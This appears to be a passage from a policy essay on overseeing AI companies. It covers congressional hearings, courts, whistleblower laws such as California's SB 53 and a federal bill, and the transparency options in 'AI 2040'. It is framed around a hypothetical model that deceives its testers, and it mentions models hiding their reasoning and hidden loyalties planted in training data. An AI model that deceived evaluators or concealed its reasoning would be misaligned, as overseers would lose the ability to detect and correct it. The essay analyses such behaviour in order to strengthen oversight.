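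In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in an open hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so in public. Americans learned the truth less than three months later, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents to journalists.

A congressional committee on AI would need technical experts on its own staff and some way to warn the public without revealing details. Otherwise, an AI company could brief the committee on a deceptive model and later claim that Congress had known about it all along.

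### Courts

Courts did little about the agency's surveillance until the leak. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. Snowden's documents gave other plaintiffs proof that the agency was collecting their phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it the following month.

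Unlike auditors and journalists, a court can make a company hand over documents, question its executives under oath and order it to stop. But somebody has to bring a case, usually a person who has already been harmed, and the model in the example has not harmed anyone. Merken and Scarcella point out that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies that conceal known dangers or make false claims about their safeguards. If the company had assured customers that its models never mislead testers, the researcher's finding could become evidence against it. The case would be much weaker without that assurance.

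Judges can also be too trusting of government claims that information must stay secret. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash from the widows of three civilians on board, without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained no obvious military secrets.

### Whistleblowers and the law

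An employee who has seen the model's reasoning doesn't have to rely on suspicion or prove standing, but may face retaliation for speaking out.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent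 body, and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed.

California's SB 53 has granted part of this since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. According to FindLaw, the employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

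Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law's special protection covers. It now applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who found the deception might not be covered if she worked on making the model faster. An outside tester would not be covered, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The danger also has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and one dishonest test might not.

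A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August. The bill would protect all employees and contractors, and the danger they report would not have to be catastrophic. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, a standard that has applied to federal employees for decades, and they could report it directly to a member of Congress.

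Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but find a serious flaw in its wording. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", and it doesn't define an appropriate response. For example, a company might retrain its model for an afternoon and then argue that the researcher had nothing left to report. Gitau and colleagues work for organisations that campaign for whistleblowers, but the flaw is plain from the text, and deleting the phrase would fix it.

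They also want the bill to protect people who go public when other channels fail or the danger is imminent. Without that change, the employee who gives the memo to *The New York Times* in *AI 2027* would have no protection. One reason for caution is that a journalist can't easily judge whether a leaked document contains a dangerous recipe. Making public disclosure a last resort seems a reasonable compromise.

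Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these rules. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The federal bill would help by requiring an employee to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the disclosure.

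### Four proposals in *AI 2040*

Whistleblowers matter most when no one else knows what is happening. In *AI 2040*, its scenario of a deal between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project considers four arrangements for how much AI research could be open.

The group's favourite option is "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Outsiders could buy computing time in the research data centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models. The model weights would stay secret, along with much of the training data, and not even the company's researchers could look at them directly. Data centres that serve customers would be separate, so people's conversations with chatbots would not become public.

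To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, all data leaving the research centres would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second, and a copy would go into a public database. Sending a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 23 days using the whole channel, or more than six years if a thief could hide it in only 1 per cent of the traffic. The protection therefore depends on people checking the traffic as well as on the speed limit.

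"Filtered transparency" would put researchers and computers inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave once both countries had approved them, perhaps with parts removed. Researchers could also go home, taking their ideas with them. "Algorithmic security" would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside. Finished models could still go to the data centres that serve customers, but the public would have to trust the auditors. The fourth possibility is to halt all large-scale AI research, which would leave little to disclose. Governments would enforce the halt by inspecting data centres.

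The group estimates very roughly that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under total research transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. Not everything would leak even under total transparency, because some advances, such as enormous training datasets, are hard to copy. The group admits it has no special expertise in security. If the figures are about right, filtered transparency is a poor compromise, because it gives up most public scrutiny and still leaks more than two-thirds as much as total transparency. Only algorithmic security, which confines the researchers, would greatly reduce leaks.

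### Why the group prefers openness

The group's main reason is that it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only a few officials could see the research, they would have to rely on experts from the companies they were regulating. Letting rival companies inspect one another would help, but all of them would still have an interest in weak rules. With open research, any competent person could challenge a safety case.

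In the example, outsiders could read the model's reasoning without waiting for the company or a whistleblower. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that if everyone could see the training, outsiders could also check companies' promises about it directly. Many companies say they avoid putting much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since that could teach models to hide what they are doing, but several have reported applying such pressure by accident.

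Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. A company might be tempted to build a model that reasons in a code nobody can read if this made the model more capable. But it would gain much less from doing so if every rival could copy the method at once.

The group's other major reason for openness is that it would make power harder to abuse. Its claim that publishing each step of training would practically end the threat of secret loyalties seems too strong. In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors concedes that people could fully audit most of the training data only by having AI systems examine it for them. Another commenter would rather inspect the weights than the code and data. A secret loyalty hidden in the closed data might therefore survive, although its creator would have many more people to fool.

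The group also concedes that total openness could encourage "safety theatre". A company that must publish every experiment may avoid tests that could embarrass it and run ones it expects to pass. It might never have given its model the hacking test, or have left the suspicious result unexplored. Requiring certain tests would reduce this problem, as would having outsiders run their own.

### Objections to the plan

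Publishing algorithms would help anyone running a secret project. Plan A assumes that governments could find nearly all the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share at 98.5 per cent and says that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The group would also try to steer companies away from the kinds of discovery that are easiest to copy. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. The risk of helping such projects is the most serious objection to publishing everything, because a government can relax secrecy later but can't withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have downloaded.

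Companies and governments would also resist total openness. The group itself expects the leading companies and much of the American executive branch to dislike it. In the discussion of the reply to Krier, one author says total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan and filtered transparency would also work. Filtered transparency makes the deal easier to imagine but gives up much of the public scrutiny that was the main reason for the deal.

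Any version of the deal needs China and the United States to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't give it a reason to make them. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which is why Washington might refuse. He reports that individual authors gave the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Even at 15 per cent, the chance of a deal that lasts a decade without serious impairment is about 8 per cent. These odds are a reason to want measures that one country could adopt alone, though they don't refute the plan, which the group presents as a recommendation.

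*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan gives little detail on how the countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree. One of the plan's authors replies that this would still be better than the present situation and invites suggestions for a better procedure. The critique also warns that the monitoring could let governments read most of what people ask AI to do. That would expose ordinary citizens to government scrutiny, which is nearly the opposite of holding governments to account.

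### When disclosure changes behaviour

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in the plan's own disaster scenarios, the monitoring works but people fail to act on what it reveals. Regulators, for example, remain too deferential to the companies. Scholars have made the same complaint about transparency for decades.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that openness removes secrecy but not necessarily deception, which does more damage to trust. She wanted institutions to provide information that others could check, and she wanted independent people with enough time and experience to judge it.

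Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford applied similar doubts to computer systems in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that exposure has little effect on people who don't fear it, and that someone who can see a system's code may still not understand what it will do. An organisation can also hide an important fact by releasing too much at once. Total research transparency would run this risk, since the reasoning from one hacking test would be among records of millions of others. AI could help outsiders search these records, provided they could trust it.

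In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), Pozen argues that American reformers once wanted openness to make government stronger and fairer, but that its supporters now often use it to limit government or to replace other regulation. California's law fits this pattern fairly well, because legislators kept the duty to disclose but removed the independent audits.

Still, disclosure sometimes works. From 1998, larger water suppliers in Massachusetts had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) estimate that this cut their violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 per cent. Information that is already public can also have an effect if it reaches new readers. American mine owners' safety records were already on a government website when a 2010 law made listed companies include them in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and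 colleagues (2017) found that official citations at those mines then fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent.

Publicity can have a larger effect when an inspector has already found a violation. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the American workplace safety agency about employers it had fined. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have.

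A later study casts doubt on the best-known success of public disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent after Los Angeles required restaurants to display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found the same fall in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and traced it to a large salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers.

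In the successful cases, the information covered things that readers already cared about and inspectors could measure, and agencies could punish violations. The deceptive model is a harder case because it has no customers who could leave, and an investor might even be impressed that it was clever enough to fool its testers. Publishing the finding would probably change the company's behaviour most if a regulator could order the company to stop using the model until someone independent had examined it.
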